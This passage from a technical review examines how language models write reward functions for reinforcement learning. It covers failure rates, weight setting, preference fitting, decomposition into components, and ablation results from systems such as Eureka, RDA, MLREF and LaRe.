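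No reward can have both outcomes, so together they account for about 32% of Eureka's rewards and 17% of URDP's. The exact figures warrant some caution because the paper used both systems as baselines for its own competing method.

In this count, rewards the agent learns nothing from are at least twice as common as rewards it exploits. Wang and colleagues found only one clear case of bonuses that were too weak, but the results are compatible because they sort errors by cause, while this count sorts them by outcome. For example, a bonus that depends on an invented field is never given, so it would count as an interface error in their study and as a reward stuck near zero in this one.

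### How often the first attempt works

Wang and colleagues also tested one-shot generation, in which the model writes a reward function once, without feedback from training. They made ten runs per task, each with a new function, and trained every policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they trained policies on the environment's own reward, without shaping, and on rewards written and tuned by people. The table gives average success rates at the end of training, with the standard deviation between runs for the one-shot rewards.

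| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% ± 47.3 | 100.0% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% ± 31.4 | 99.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% ± 37.1 | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% ± 7.8 | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% ± 32.6 | 63.6% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% ± 6.5 | 17.7% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% |

The 58% average for DoorKey-8×8 is misleading on its own. The standard deviation across the ten runs is 47 points, close to the maximum of about 52 possible with that mean. Most runs must therefore have ended near 0% or 100%, with the generated reward working either hardly at all or almost perfectly.

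The agent reaches 99.8% on DoorKey-5×5 without a generated reward, so adding one can hardly help. The drop to 85.3% could come from just two bad functions among the ten. The loss on FourRooms is smaller but more consistent. There the agent has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, with no keys or doors to serve as milestones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra bonuses interfered with exploration.

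To find out how much of the variation comes from the reward function and how much from chance in training, Wang and colleagues took five generated functions and trained a policy under each with the same five random seeds, 25 runs in all. The idea behind this design is that the variance of the success rate Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_f(E[Y | f]) + E_f(Var[Y | f])

The first term measures how much the average result differs from one function f to another, and the second measures how much results vary when the function stays the same. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance and the training seed for none, with 4% left over. The 95% interval for the function's share is wide (66% to 100%) because the estimate rests on only five functions, but even the lower end is more than half the variance.

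Training again with a bad function won't help on this puzzle, but generating another function may. If each function has a 58% chance of working, at least one of three should work about 1 − 0.42³ = 93% of the time. When Wang and colleagues generated three functions and kept the one that did best in a short trial, average success was 92.3%.

The pattern is less clear on other tasks. On KeyCorridor, the function's estimated share of the variation was 50%, but the interval runs from 0% to 90%. The rest was left-over variation, which includes cases where a function works with some seeds and fails with others. The function's share was only 19% for Reacher and 7% for Hopper, a one-legged robot, also with very wide intervals. A better reward function would probably make less difference on those two tasks.

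### Human designers make similar mistakes

People also write faulty rewards, even for very simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward in one-hour sessions. Most were PhD students, and the rest included master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. They received $40, plus $10 if their agents finished in the top ten.

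The task was a version of the food-and-water grid world from Singh and colleagues, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train agents and change the rewards as they went.

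Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked, for all 12 placements of food and water, whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best possible policy did. The rewards of 53% of participants failed for at least one placement. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. On the larger of the study's two grids, the longest walk from water to food takes 16 steps, and an agent has only a 0.9¹⁶, or roughly 19%, chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, which makes staying near the water much more attractive.

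One participant's reward shows how this goes wrong:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This reward, written by a person, is an example of reward flooding, because the best policy under it is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, or about 60 over the episode. If it leaves for the food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 per step until it gets back. The reward has this flaw even though its ranking looks sensible, with being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best state and being both as the worst.

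Booth and colleagues trace such errors to the way people think about rewards. In the sessions, 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant said that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because it would collect that reward at the water instead of looking for food. But the same participant's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Nearly all participants (97%) added extra rewards of this kind, although all the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

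Participants in the study also fit their rewards too closely to one learning set-up. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents under 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by result. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Failure rates for generated rewards probably also depend on the learning set-up, but Wang and colleagues used only PPO.

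The 53% cannot be compared directly with any of the figures for language models. Participants in this study could train several agents before submitting, which makes the task easier than one-shot generation. They also chose only four numbers, so they could not misread an action code or invent a variable. The human-written rewards in the experiments by Wang and colleagues allow a closer comparison, although people had tuned the bonuses in them and the model had only one attempt. On the two DoorKey puzzles, the human-written rewards were much more reliable than the generated ones. On the other five tasks in the table, the averages differ by about three points at most, and on FourRooms the human-written reward also did worse than no shaping.

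## Who sets the weights, and what happens when they are wrong?

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one thing the learner will give up for another. The instruction "Run fast without wasting energy" names two components but doesn't specify how much speed to give up to save a given amount of energy.

### How much one wrong number changes

Suppose a robot runs at speed v = 2u, where u is its effort, and the reward at each step is its speed minus a penalty for effort:

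R = v − wu² = 2u − wu²

The derivative, 2 − 2wu, is zero at u = 1/w, so the best speed is 2/w. The robot should run at 2 metres per second if w = 1 and at 0.2 metres per second if w = 10. A tenfold error in w changes the speed tenfold, although both components are correct. A change of units can have an even larger effect. If the simulator reports effort in units ten times smaller, u² becomes a hundred times larger, and with the same w the best speed falls to a hundredth of its previous value.

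A component's temperature also matters. In the component exp(−d/τ), d is the distance to a target and τ is the temperature. Some code multiplies the distance by the temperature instead, so a high temperature in that code acts like a low τ. The table shows how much the component rises when the robot moves 1 cm closer to the target.

| τ | Starting 50 cm away | Starting 2 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.00001 | 0.15 |
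| 50 cm | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 5 m | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With τ = 5 cm, the robot gets almost no signal from 50 cm away, and even a movement penalty of 0.001 is a hundred times larger than the gain from moving closer. Increasing the weight is a poor remedy because it would have to be about 740 times larger to match the second row at 50 cm, and the component would then outweigh all the others near the target. The slope at distance d is greatest when τ = d, so no single temperature suits every distance. Some designers therefore use a coarse and a fine term together, as MotrixLab does in its cube task.

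The target earns the most reward at every temperature in the table, so a wrong temperature mainly affects whether the learner finds the intended behaviour. A wrong weight, however, can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### When the language model guesses

In most systems the language model chooses the first weights while it writes the code. It has usually seen the variable names but not the values they take in the simulator, so it has little basis for choosing them. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, print a GPT-4 reward for opening a drawer in which six of the seven weights are 1.0 and the seventh is 0.1. Two of the components, "alignment" and "approach", both equal minus the distance from the gripper to the handle, so reaching for the handle counts twice as much as the weights suggest.

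Such guesses are sometimes good enough. When Zeng and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4's original numbers, the policies succeeded 97% of the time at opening a cabinet door, 69% at pushing a chair and 1% at picking up a cube. Changing the numbers during training, while keeping the same components, brought results on the cube task close to those of the expert-written reward, so the original numbers had caused the failure there.

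An ordinary optimisation program can also set the weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), which presents the URDP system, attributes much of the poor learning under earlier generated rewards to badly chosen weights. URDP uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the benchmark score depends on the weights and uses it to choose the next set to try. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better results from Bayesian optimisation than from letting the language model tune the weights. Both findings come from tests of the papers' own systems. Bayesian optimisation also depends on a trustworthy benchmark score, since it will find whatever weights raise that score.

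### When the model revises weights from a training log

During reflection, Eureka prompts the language model to rescale any reward component that is much larger than the rest. This assumes that a large component has a large influence, which is often false. In an episode of fixed length, a constant bonus of 10 per step dominates the log but has no effect on which policy is best, because every policy receives the same total from it. A component that differs by only 0.1 between two behaviours can determine which one earns more reward.

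The model also can't tell from the logged components alone whether the running robot's w is wrong. At the speed that maximises reward, the robot gains 2/w for speed and loses 1/w for effort, so the ratio is 2 to 1 whatever w is, whether that speed is 0.2 metres per second or 20. To see that w is wrong, the model needs to know what speed the designer wanted.

Revisions like these make up most of the later rounds in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The paper suggests that this may be why those rounds add less than the early ones, but the benchmark did not test that explanation separately. The early weights may already have been good enough on many tasks, or the model may be bad at tuning them.

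### Fitting weights to ranked attempts

Judging which of two attempts is better is often easier than choosing a number. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this to learn rewards from people, who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats total reward like a chess rating. The difference between two totals gives the probability that the judge prefers attempt A to attempt B:

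P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_w(B) − R_w(A)))

R_w(A) is the sum of rewards over attempt A with weights w. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise the loss

L(w) = −Σ log P(A ≻ B)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the judge preferred A.

Zeng and colleagues describe a drawer task in which this corrects a bad weight. The reward for reaching was high compared with the reward for pulling, and clumsy pulls tended to lose contact with the handle, so the policy learned to touch the handle and stay there. GPT-4, which judged the attempts, preferred those that pulled the drawer further. As an illustration, suppose attempt A pulls the drawer and attempt B only holds the handle. Before weighting, A scores 6 for contact and 3 for pulling, while B scores 10 for contact and 0 for pulling. With a weight of 1 for contact and 0.5 for pulling, A earns 7.5 and B earns 10. A's predicted chance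 of being preferred is then only 8%, and the loss is 2.6. Raising the pulling weight to 2 gives A a total of 12 while B stays at 10, so A's chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

Their system, Self-Alignment, repeats this correction throughout training:

1. At regular intervals (every 10,000 steps in one simulator), it collects up to ten attempts and describes each to GPT-4 as a short list of values, such as the distance to the handle.
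2. GPT-4 ranks the attempts, and a program compares this ranking with the one the current reward gives.
3. The program searches for new parameters using the pairs on which the two rankings disagree and an equal number on which they agree. It accepts the new values only if they reduce the disagreement.
4. If the rankings already agree but the policy still rarely succeeds, GPT-4 suggests which parameters to change. The program uses only the direction of each suggestion, up or down, and does its own search for the size.

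On the chair task, the ranking step alone raised success from 69% to 74%, GPT-4's suggestions alone raised it to 76%, and the two together raised it to 84%. The standard deviations over five seeds were between 10 and 16 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues also report 100% success on a door task where Eureka got 0%. But they trained each Eureka policy for only five epochs before feedback, and they say visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs.

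The method assumes that the judge ranks correctly, and GPT-4 did not always do so. In one case it ranked five grippers by distance from a drawer and put the closest, at 0.0168, in fourth place. In another, told to "open the cabinet drawer", GPT-4 seems to have treated any opening as success. It ranked a drawer that was barely open above two that were open much further, because the gripper was better aligned. Adding "as much as possible" to the description removed the ambiguity. GPT-4 also received values from only the last step, so it could not judge how the robot got there. Zeng and colleagues say this fails for tasks such as walking in an S shape.

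*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single judge with several critics, which are short programs that a language model writes to compare segments of attempts. According to the summary of *R\**, the system keeps a comparison when at least three of five critics agree, then fits the reward's parameters to the comparisons it kept. If every critic had to pick a winner, three of five would always agree, so the rule discards doubtful pairs only if critics can also declare a tie. Voting helps most when the critics make different mistakes. Five independent critics that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 94% of the time, but five critics based on the same misreading of the task are no better than one.

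Li and colleagues report that R\* beat both Eureka and human-written rewards. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared methods on nearly equal budgets and found that R\* had no consistent lead over those that don't fit their parameters this way. R\* also differs from Eureka in how it combines components, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the fitting.

Even perfect rankings may not determine every weight. If no attempt in the comparisons moves the drawer, the pulling component is equal in every pair, so the data contain no information about its weight. Rankings don't determine the overall scale either, because multiplying every weight by ten keeps the same order and only makes the predicted preferences more certain. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales a fitted reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.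 The scale matters if the designer later adds a component that was not in the fit, such as a penalty for effort.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that, more generally, a reward that predicts comparisons well may still train a suboptimal policy. Training can also lead to behaviour unlike anything the judge has compared. Collecting new attempts as the policy changes, as Self-Alignment does, reduces this problem.

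### Taking correlation for contribution

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, compute weights partly from the training log. Their system keeps a pool of separately written components and gives each one two credit scores. For the first, called LLM credit, the language model selects components and proposes weights, which a program rescales to add up to 1. The second, correlation credit, measures how closely a component followed the policy's performance during the previous round of training:

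c = ½ max corr(P, r) + ½ max corr(ΔP, Δr)

P is the performance curve, r is the component's curve, and ΔP and Δr are their changes over 30 training steps. Each maximum is over delays of 0 to 10 steps, since a change in a component may affect performance only later. The program smooths both scores across rounds. It uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.25 to convert the correlations to positive shares that also add up to 1. A component's weight is the average of its two shares.

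The softmax makes moderate differences in correlation count for a lot. Here is an invented example for the drawer task, without the smoothing across rounds:

| Component | Share from the model | Correlation | Share from correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the handle | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Pull the drawer | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Avoid collisions | 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

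The language model gave pulling three times the weight of reaching, but reaching ends up with the larger weight. The correlation for reaching could be high only because reaching was the skill that improved in that round. The collision component has a negative correlation, perhaps because the robot hits the cabinet more often once it starts working nearby. The component therefore loses half its weight just when it becomes useful. A component for keeping balance might stay flat throughout training and show almost no correlation, even though the robot would fall over without it.

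Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If one component ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, they can have the same correlation and get the same weight, but the second will count a hundred times as much in the total. The prompts in MLREF suggest normalising components and instruct the model to rescale any that are much too large, so the weights still depend on the model doing this well. Removing a component, retraining and seeing how far performance drops would measure its contribution more directly, but this would require training at least one extra policy per component.

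Despite these problems, the method did better than the language model alone in the paper's own test. When Liu and colleagues removed the weight optimisation on three tasks, leaving the language model to choose the components and weights without correlation credit, average performance fell to 63.9% of the full system's.

| Task | Full system | Without weight optimisation | Share of full performance |
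|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 11.68 ± 1.14 | 94% |
| Bottle Cap | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 0.829 ± 0.338 | 84% |
| Block Stack | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.044 ± 0.025 | 14% |

Most of the loss comes from Block Stack; the other two tasks average 89%. The full system's result on Block Stack also varied widely between seeds. Each figure comes from five policies trained with one final reward, the best from three searches, so the test doesn't show how much the results would change with another set of searches. The test also removed the method's bonus for trying rarely used components, so the correlations may not explain the whole difference.

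### When the right weights change during training

Weights that help a robot learn one part of a task can make the next part harder to learn. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had this problem in the RDA paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulated humanoid that had to catch a basketball and throw it into a basket. They consistently found that the rewards for catching suppressed exploration of throwing.

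Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step while it holds a ball and a single reward of 50 for a basket, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no time limit. Holding the ball forever is worth 10. A throw that goes in 80% of the time is worth 40, so the best policy is to throw. But early in training, when only 1% of throws go in, a throw is worth 0.5. Throwing is worth more than holding only once the success rate passes 20%, and the robot may stop trying to throw long before it reaches that rate.

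Cutting the holding reward to 0.004 would make throwing worthwhile even early in training, since holding would then be worth only 0.4. It would also leave the robot with very little reward for learning to catch. Raising the reward for a basket to 2,000 would create much the same imbalance, because the catching reward would be tiny in comparison. Some fixed weights might still work with a learner that explores well, but a weight that is right for the final policy can be wrong early in training. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask it is in, which could help it explore each one, but they leave this for future work.

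Self-Alignment changes the weights as the robot learns. In the cube task, the updates first favoured reaching, then grasping once some attempts included a grasp, and then carrying the cube to the goal. In a peg-insertion task, GPT-4 recommended a lower weight for approaching the peg once the robot was holding it. Zeng and colleagues note that a new policy trained only with the final weights may do worse than one trained while the weights were changing. An engineer would need the history of the weights as well as the final code to find out why a policy trained with changing weights behaves the way it does.

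## Does coding each part of the task as a separate reward component reduce hidden errors?

Nearly all the generated rewards described so far are weighted sums, so language models already split most tasks into parts. Some systems also have the model plan, write or test each part separately. This should make mistakes within a component easier to avoid and find, but it helps much less with mistakes in how the components are combined. The overall effect on hidden errors is hard to judge because the published experiments measure how well trained policies perform, not how many hidden errors the code contains.

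### Four practices called decomposition

Papers on reward design use "decomposition" for at least four practices:

- The model writes one function made of named components, as in Eureka.
- The model lists the subtasks first, then writes the whole function with that list in the prompt, as in RDA.
- The model describes the components in one call and codes them in others, as in MLREF.
- The feedback after training covers each part separately. Eureka reports the value of every component, and RDA reports a score for every subtask.

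RDA's prompt suggests about five subtasks for a simple task and about ten for a long one. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target with both hands. The model divided this into seven subtasks, from a stable upright stance to a stop near the target. The printed reward function has 12 components because some subtasks need more than one.

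MLREF separates the parts more strictly. The model first writes four to six specifications, each with a name, input variables and a description of what the component should do. It then turns each specification into a short Python function, which Liu and colleagues call a module. A program computes a weighted sum of at most five modules, using weights that cannot be negative. The modules stay in a pool so later rounds can reuse them.

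Evidence about one of these practices doesn't automatically apply to the others. For example, a system can give detailed feedback on components that the model wrote all at once, or write modules separately and report only a total score.

### Writing, testing and replacing one part at a time

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) argues for dividing a reward into small components that a system can test. In its method, ERFSL, the model writes one component for each of the user's requirements, and the system tests each component separately. Feedback on the whole reward would leave it unclear which component to correct. If a component fails, the model acts as a critic, listing possible reasons for the failure and reviewing the environment code and the requirement, and then writes a corrected function. *ERFSL* (2026),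 a short later account of the method, adds that the requirements become specific numerical targets, such as zero constraint violations, which gives each test a definite criterion.

Unlike most systems, ERFSL also prompts the user to supply missing variables. The model may still invent a variable when the environment description lacks one that a component needs, but the user then knows to supply it. In the MiniGrid functions that read their fields with `info.get`, by contrast, the agent never received a bonus that depended on an invented field.

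The package reward in the RDA paper contains a mistake that a test of one component could have caught. The environment gives the robot's standing height as 1.65 m and has a function for the height of its head. The generated code compares that number with the height of the pelvis instead. In simplified form:

```python
height_error = abs(pelvis_height - 1.65)
upright_height = exp(-(height_error / 0.20) ** 2)
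```

The pelvis of a standing robot this tall is about 1 m above the ground, so the error is about 0.65 m and the component is about 0.00003, when it should be close to 1. Putting the simulated robot in its normal standing pose and printing this one value would reveal the problem. The problem is much harder to see in the total reward, because 11 other components are changing at the same time. One of them rewards an upright torso, so the robot still gets some reward for not falling over.

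This function contained the mistake even though it came from a system that lists subtasks, names its components and logs each one. A log would have shown a component stuck near zero, but not why. If the model then changed only the scale, from 0.20 to 0.65, the value for a standing robot would rise to 0.37, which looks better in the log, but the code would still be comparing the height of the pelvis with the height of the head.

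Small pieces are also easier to replace. After each round, the model in MLREF can add a module, delete one, rewrite a module's code, or rewrite both its code and its specification, while leaving the other modules unchanged. A system that rewrites the whole function to correct one component can easily break another. MLREF trains three versions of the module pool in parallel. It discards versions that score too far below the best earlier result and merges the rest. If none is good enough, it returns to the previous pool.

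Splitting an existing reward into components is easier to check than writing a new reward, because the components can be compared with the original. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 splits an existing reward into labelled components to explain a trained policy to an engineer. The example is a system of four water tanks, where the reward has a penalty for each of two water levels that miss their targets and another for abrupt changes in the pump voltages. If the split is correct, the components add up to the original reward in every state, which a program can test on thousands of states. The paper's error counts are for generated control policies, so they don't show how often the splits were wrong.

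### Errors in the split

A list of subtasks can omit a requirement that applies throughout the task, because the requirement doesn't obviously belong to any one subtask. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water to a table, and a language model divides the task into grasping, lifting, carrying and placing. Each component may be correct, and the robot may still spill the water. The component logs won't show the problem, since none of the components measures spilling.

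The boundary between two subtasks can also be in the wrong place. In another RDA example, a robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket. The fourth subtask was to bring the charger to the socket and align it, and the fifth was to insert it. The trained policy carried the charger to the socket and then hovered in front of it until the episode ended. The language model changed the fourth subtask to require gentle contact with the opening, so that hovering no longer completed it. RDA's prompt lets the model change only one subtask per revision and keeps the total number the same, so the model can add a missing requirement only by rewording an existing subtask.

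Splitting can lead to double counting as well. The first charger reward that Lee and colleagues print contains these components, among others:

| Component | Largest value per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper close to the charger | 1.0 |
| Gripper at the charger's height | 0.3 |
| Gripper aligned with the charger | 0.5 |
| Charger grasped | 1.5 |
| Gripper very close to the charger during a grasp | 0.5 |
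| Charger close to its goal during a grasp | 2.0 |
| Charger aligned with its goal during a grasp | 1.0 |

Three of these components measure the distance between gripper and charger in slightly different ways. The robot can earn a total of 3.8 per step just for holding the charger, compared with 3.0 for bringing it to the socket and aligning it. This probably does little harm here, because the robot holds the charger the whole time and gets the 3.8 whichever way it moves. The duplicates would matter in a task where the robot has to let go, such as throwing a ball, because each one adds to the reward the robot loses by releasing the object.

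### Errors that exist only in the combination

Some rewards are wrong even though every component measures exactly what its name suggests. Suppose, for example, that a reward for pushing a package has two components. The contact component averages the contact scores of the two hands, and the progress component measures how fast the package moves towards the target. The robot can lean on the package with its torso while one hand loosely touches it, or it can push properly with both hands, which is slower at first.

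| Behaviour | Contact | Progress | Sum | Progress counts only if both hands touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with the torso | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Push with both hands | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Adding the components gives pushing with the torso a higher reward than pushing with two hands, because progress counts even when the robot doesn't have both hands on the package. Tests of the separate components would miss this mistake, because two-handed pushing does have more contact and torso pushing does move the package faster. If progress counts only while both hands touch the package, two-handed pushing scores 1.15 and torso pushing scores 0.2.

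A higher weight on contact would also work here, but only if it is above 0.85/0.8, or about 1.06, and a slightly faster way of leaning on the package would raise that threshold. The condition on progress, often called a gate, doesn't depend on such a close balance. But it gives the robot no reward for progress until both hands are in place, so the contact component has to guide it there.

RDA made the same kind of change to its package reward. The trained humanoid had leaned its upper body against the package and pushed it that way. The model's notes blame the rewards for forward motion and progress, which outweighed the reward for hand contact. The revised code includes a gate, which in simplified form is:

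```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward = forward * both_hands
progress = progress * both_hands
```

Using the minimum matters because the average contact score can be above zero even when one hand makes no contact. With scores of 0.4 for the left hand and 0 for the right, the average is 0.2 but the minimum is 0. The first printed version already multiplied its forward-speed component by a gate based on average contact, but it had no gate on progress towards the target. The revision also raised the weight of hand contact and lowered that of forward speed, and the two printed versions differ in other ways, so the later improvement in the robot's behaviour can't be attributed to the gate alone.

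The new contact score is also flawed because it measures how close each hand is to the centre of the package's rear face, rather than whether it touches the package. The score is exp(−5d), where d is the distance in metres, so with the hands 20 cm either side of the centre, the gate is at most about 0.37. Hands held together near the centre score higher, even if they hover just off the surface.

The charger example also needed a gate. The robot had been turning the charger to the right angle in mid-air without bringing it closer to the socket, so the model multiplied the alignment reward by a measure of how close the charger was to the socket.

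MLREF cannot add such a gate between two modules by changing their weights, because in a weighted sum, progress contributes the same amount whether or not the hands touch the package. With a gate, progress would contribute nothing without contact. The model can still put the gate inside a single module that uses both the hand positions and the package's speed. But it then has to identify the interaction when it writes the specification, and the module no longer covers just one aspect of the task. The prompts in MLREF seem to allow for this problem, since they instruct the model to avoid over-decomposition and not to assume that a task has well-defined stages.

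### A finishing bonus that is too small

The first package reward has another fault that appears only when its components are added together. Success earns a bonus of 8, more than 50 times the largest weight of any other component, but it also ends the episode, which stops the rewards that the other components give at every step. Lee and colleagues trained the humanoid with a discount factor of 0.98, so a steady reward of r per step is worth up to 50r.

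Suppose the robot stops the package 12 cm from the target, just outside the 10 cm needed for success, and stands upright beside it. The component for an upright torso gives up to 0.15 per step, and the one for closeness to the target gives about 0.144. Together they are worth 50 × 0.294, or about 14.7. Finishing gives a bonus of 8, at most 1.1 from everything else in the final step, and nothing afterwards. The best policy under this reward is therefore to leave the task unfinished, which is another case of reward flooding. Raising the bonus to about 50 would remove the incentive to do this.

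The example trajectory for this task matches that prediction. The package stops close to the target, and the robot stays pressed against it until the time limit without succeeding. The component names in the log differ from those in the printed function, so the trajectory may belong to another version of the reward. The policy may also have lacked the precision to cover the last few centimetres. In either case, testing each component separately would not have found the fault, because the bonus is the wrong size only in relation to the other components, the discount factor and the rule that ends the episode.

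### How much could separate testing help?

How much separate components reduce hidden errors depends on the share of faults that lie in the way the components combine. For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose a reward has six components, each with a 5% chance of a silent error, and a further 10% chance of a fault in the way they combine. Assume the errors are independent.

| | No separate tests | Tests catch 80% of component errors |
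|---|---|---|
| At least one faulty component | 26% | 6% |
| Faulty combination | 10% | 10% |
| At least one fault of either kind | 34% | 15% |

In this example, testing each component separately cuts the share of faulty rewards by more than half, but most of the faulty rewards that remain combine their components incorrectly. If combination faults were much more common than component faults, testing the components separately would barely help.

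Splitting the reward into more components may also create more combinations to get wrong. Six components form 15 pairs, and the 12 in the package reward form 66. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to notice the ones that do. Reward flooding, the most common fault in the functions that Wang and colleagues read, is often a problem with how components combine. Testing components separately is better suited to catching the second most common fault, misreading the environment.

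### What the ablations measured

Lee and colleagues added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks, with three random seeds each. This is the reverse of an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much performance drops.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training that starts from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
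| With visual analysis of the robot's attempts as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| With subtasks as well (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The visual analysis produced nearly all of the gain in alignment, which is a vision-language model's rating of how well the behaviour follows the instruction. Adding subtasks then changed alignment by only 0.02 but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise in success to the charger task, where separate subtasks may help the system assign credit for the delicate insertion step.

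With two tasks and three seeds, there were only six runs, so one failed run would lower average success from 1.0 to 0.83. The last step also added subtasks to both the reward-writing prompt and the analysis of attempts, so the gain could come from better code, better feedback or both. The Eureka baseline's prompt already asked for a weighted sum of components, each scaled between 0 and 1 and logged by name. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a list of subtasks to a reward that already had named components.

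Liu and colleagues removed the module pool from MLREF on three tasks, so the model wrote a complete reward function in each round, much as in Eureka. Average performance fell to 73.2% of the full system's.

| Task | Full MLREF | Without the pool | Share of full performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 11.51 ± 0.64 | 92% |
| Bottle Cap | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 100% |
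| Block Stack | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.085 ± 0.040 | 27% |

Almost all of the loss again comes from Block Stack, where results vary widely. Removing the pool also meant that good components no longer carried over reliably from round to round. Keeping good components could improve results even if separately written code contained just as many errors. Liu and colleagues believe that separating specification from coding improves the code, but none of their ablations merged those two steps while keeping the pool.

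The version without the pool probably also lost MLREF's correlation-based weights, because the language model wrote its own weights into each complete function. The version that kept the pool but let the language model set all the weights may be a closer comparison. It reached 63.9% of full performance, compared with 73.2% for the version without the pool. Results vary too much between seeds to rank the two, but they don't suggest that separate modules help without the correlation-based weights.

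In the main comparison, MLREF's average was 25.2% higher than the better of Eureka and RF-Agent on one group of tasks and 6.6% higher on the other. But it had the best result on only six of 17 tasks. On Shadow Hand, where a robot hand turns an object, it averaged 11.75 compared with Eureka's 17.11. MLREF's advantage is uneven, and its module pool is only one of several differences between it and the other two systems.

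The broadest test is in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which switched 30 design choices on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. It used nine tasks with five seeds for each combination, and measured each effect as

Δ = (score with the choice − score without it) / standard deviation of the baseline scores

Dividing by the standard deviation puts tasks with different scoring scales on a common footing. Only four choices clearly helped:

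- keeping the policy from the point in training when its own reward was highest
- summarising the feedback
- using task success to rank the candidates
- giving the model the last four turns of its history

Four of the other 26 choices involve decomposition, and none showed a clear benefit. One listed subtasks in the prompt, another revised that list alongside the reward, a third gave feedback on each component, and the fourth combined two changes by having the function return its components and then reporting on them.

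Decomposition may still be useful despite this result. A small benefit could easily go unnoticed with nine tasks, and these tasks were short. Six were single manipulations, such as closing a window or pushing an object, and three were simple control problems. A list of subtasks should help most with long tasks like the package delivery, but the ablation included none. A strong language model may also plan the stages of a short task without help. The benchmark team's two methods kept RDA's subtask list and subtask feedback, but the team did not show that these contributed to the methods' high ranking.

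### Letting a program learn the combination

If the model is better at writing components than at combining them, a learning algorithm could combine them instead. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LaRe that does this for tasks in which the agent gets a single reward at the end of an episode, with no indication of which steps were good.

GPT-4o writes a function φ that turns each state and action into about five numbers, which the paper calls latent rewards. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, they cover things like the height of the torso, its stability and safe control. The language model doesn't add these numbers up or give them weights. A small neural network f, called the decoder, learns to turn them into one reward per step by minimising

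L = E[(R(τ) − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²]

R(τ) is the true score of a whole episode τ, and the sum runs over its steps. The decoder therefore learns step rewards that add up to that score, and the agent trains on those rewards.

In principle, the decoder can correct several kinds of mistake. It can learn to reverse a component that has the wrong sign and to ignore one that never changes. Because it isn't limited to a weighted sum, it can also learn that progress counts only when both hands touch the package. The faulty code remains but does less harm. The decoder can learn these corrections only if the episodes collected so far include the differences it needs to learn from. If the robot has never pushed with both hands, for example, the decoder has no data about the value of doing so.

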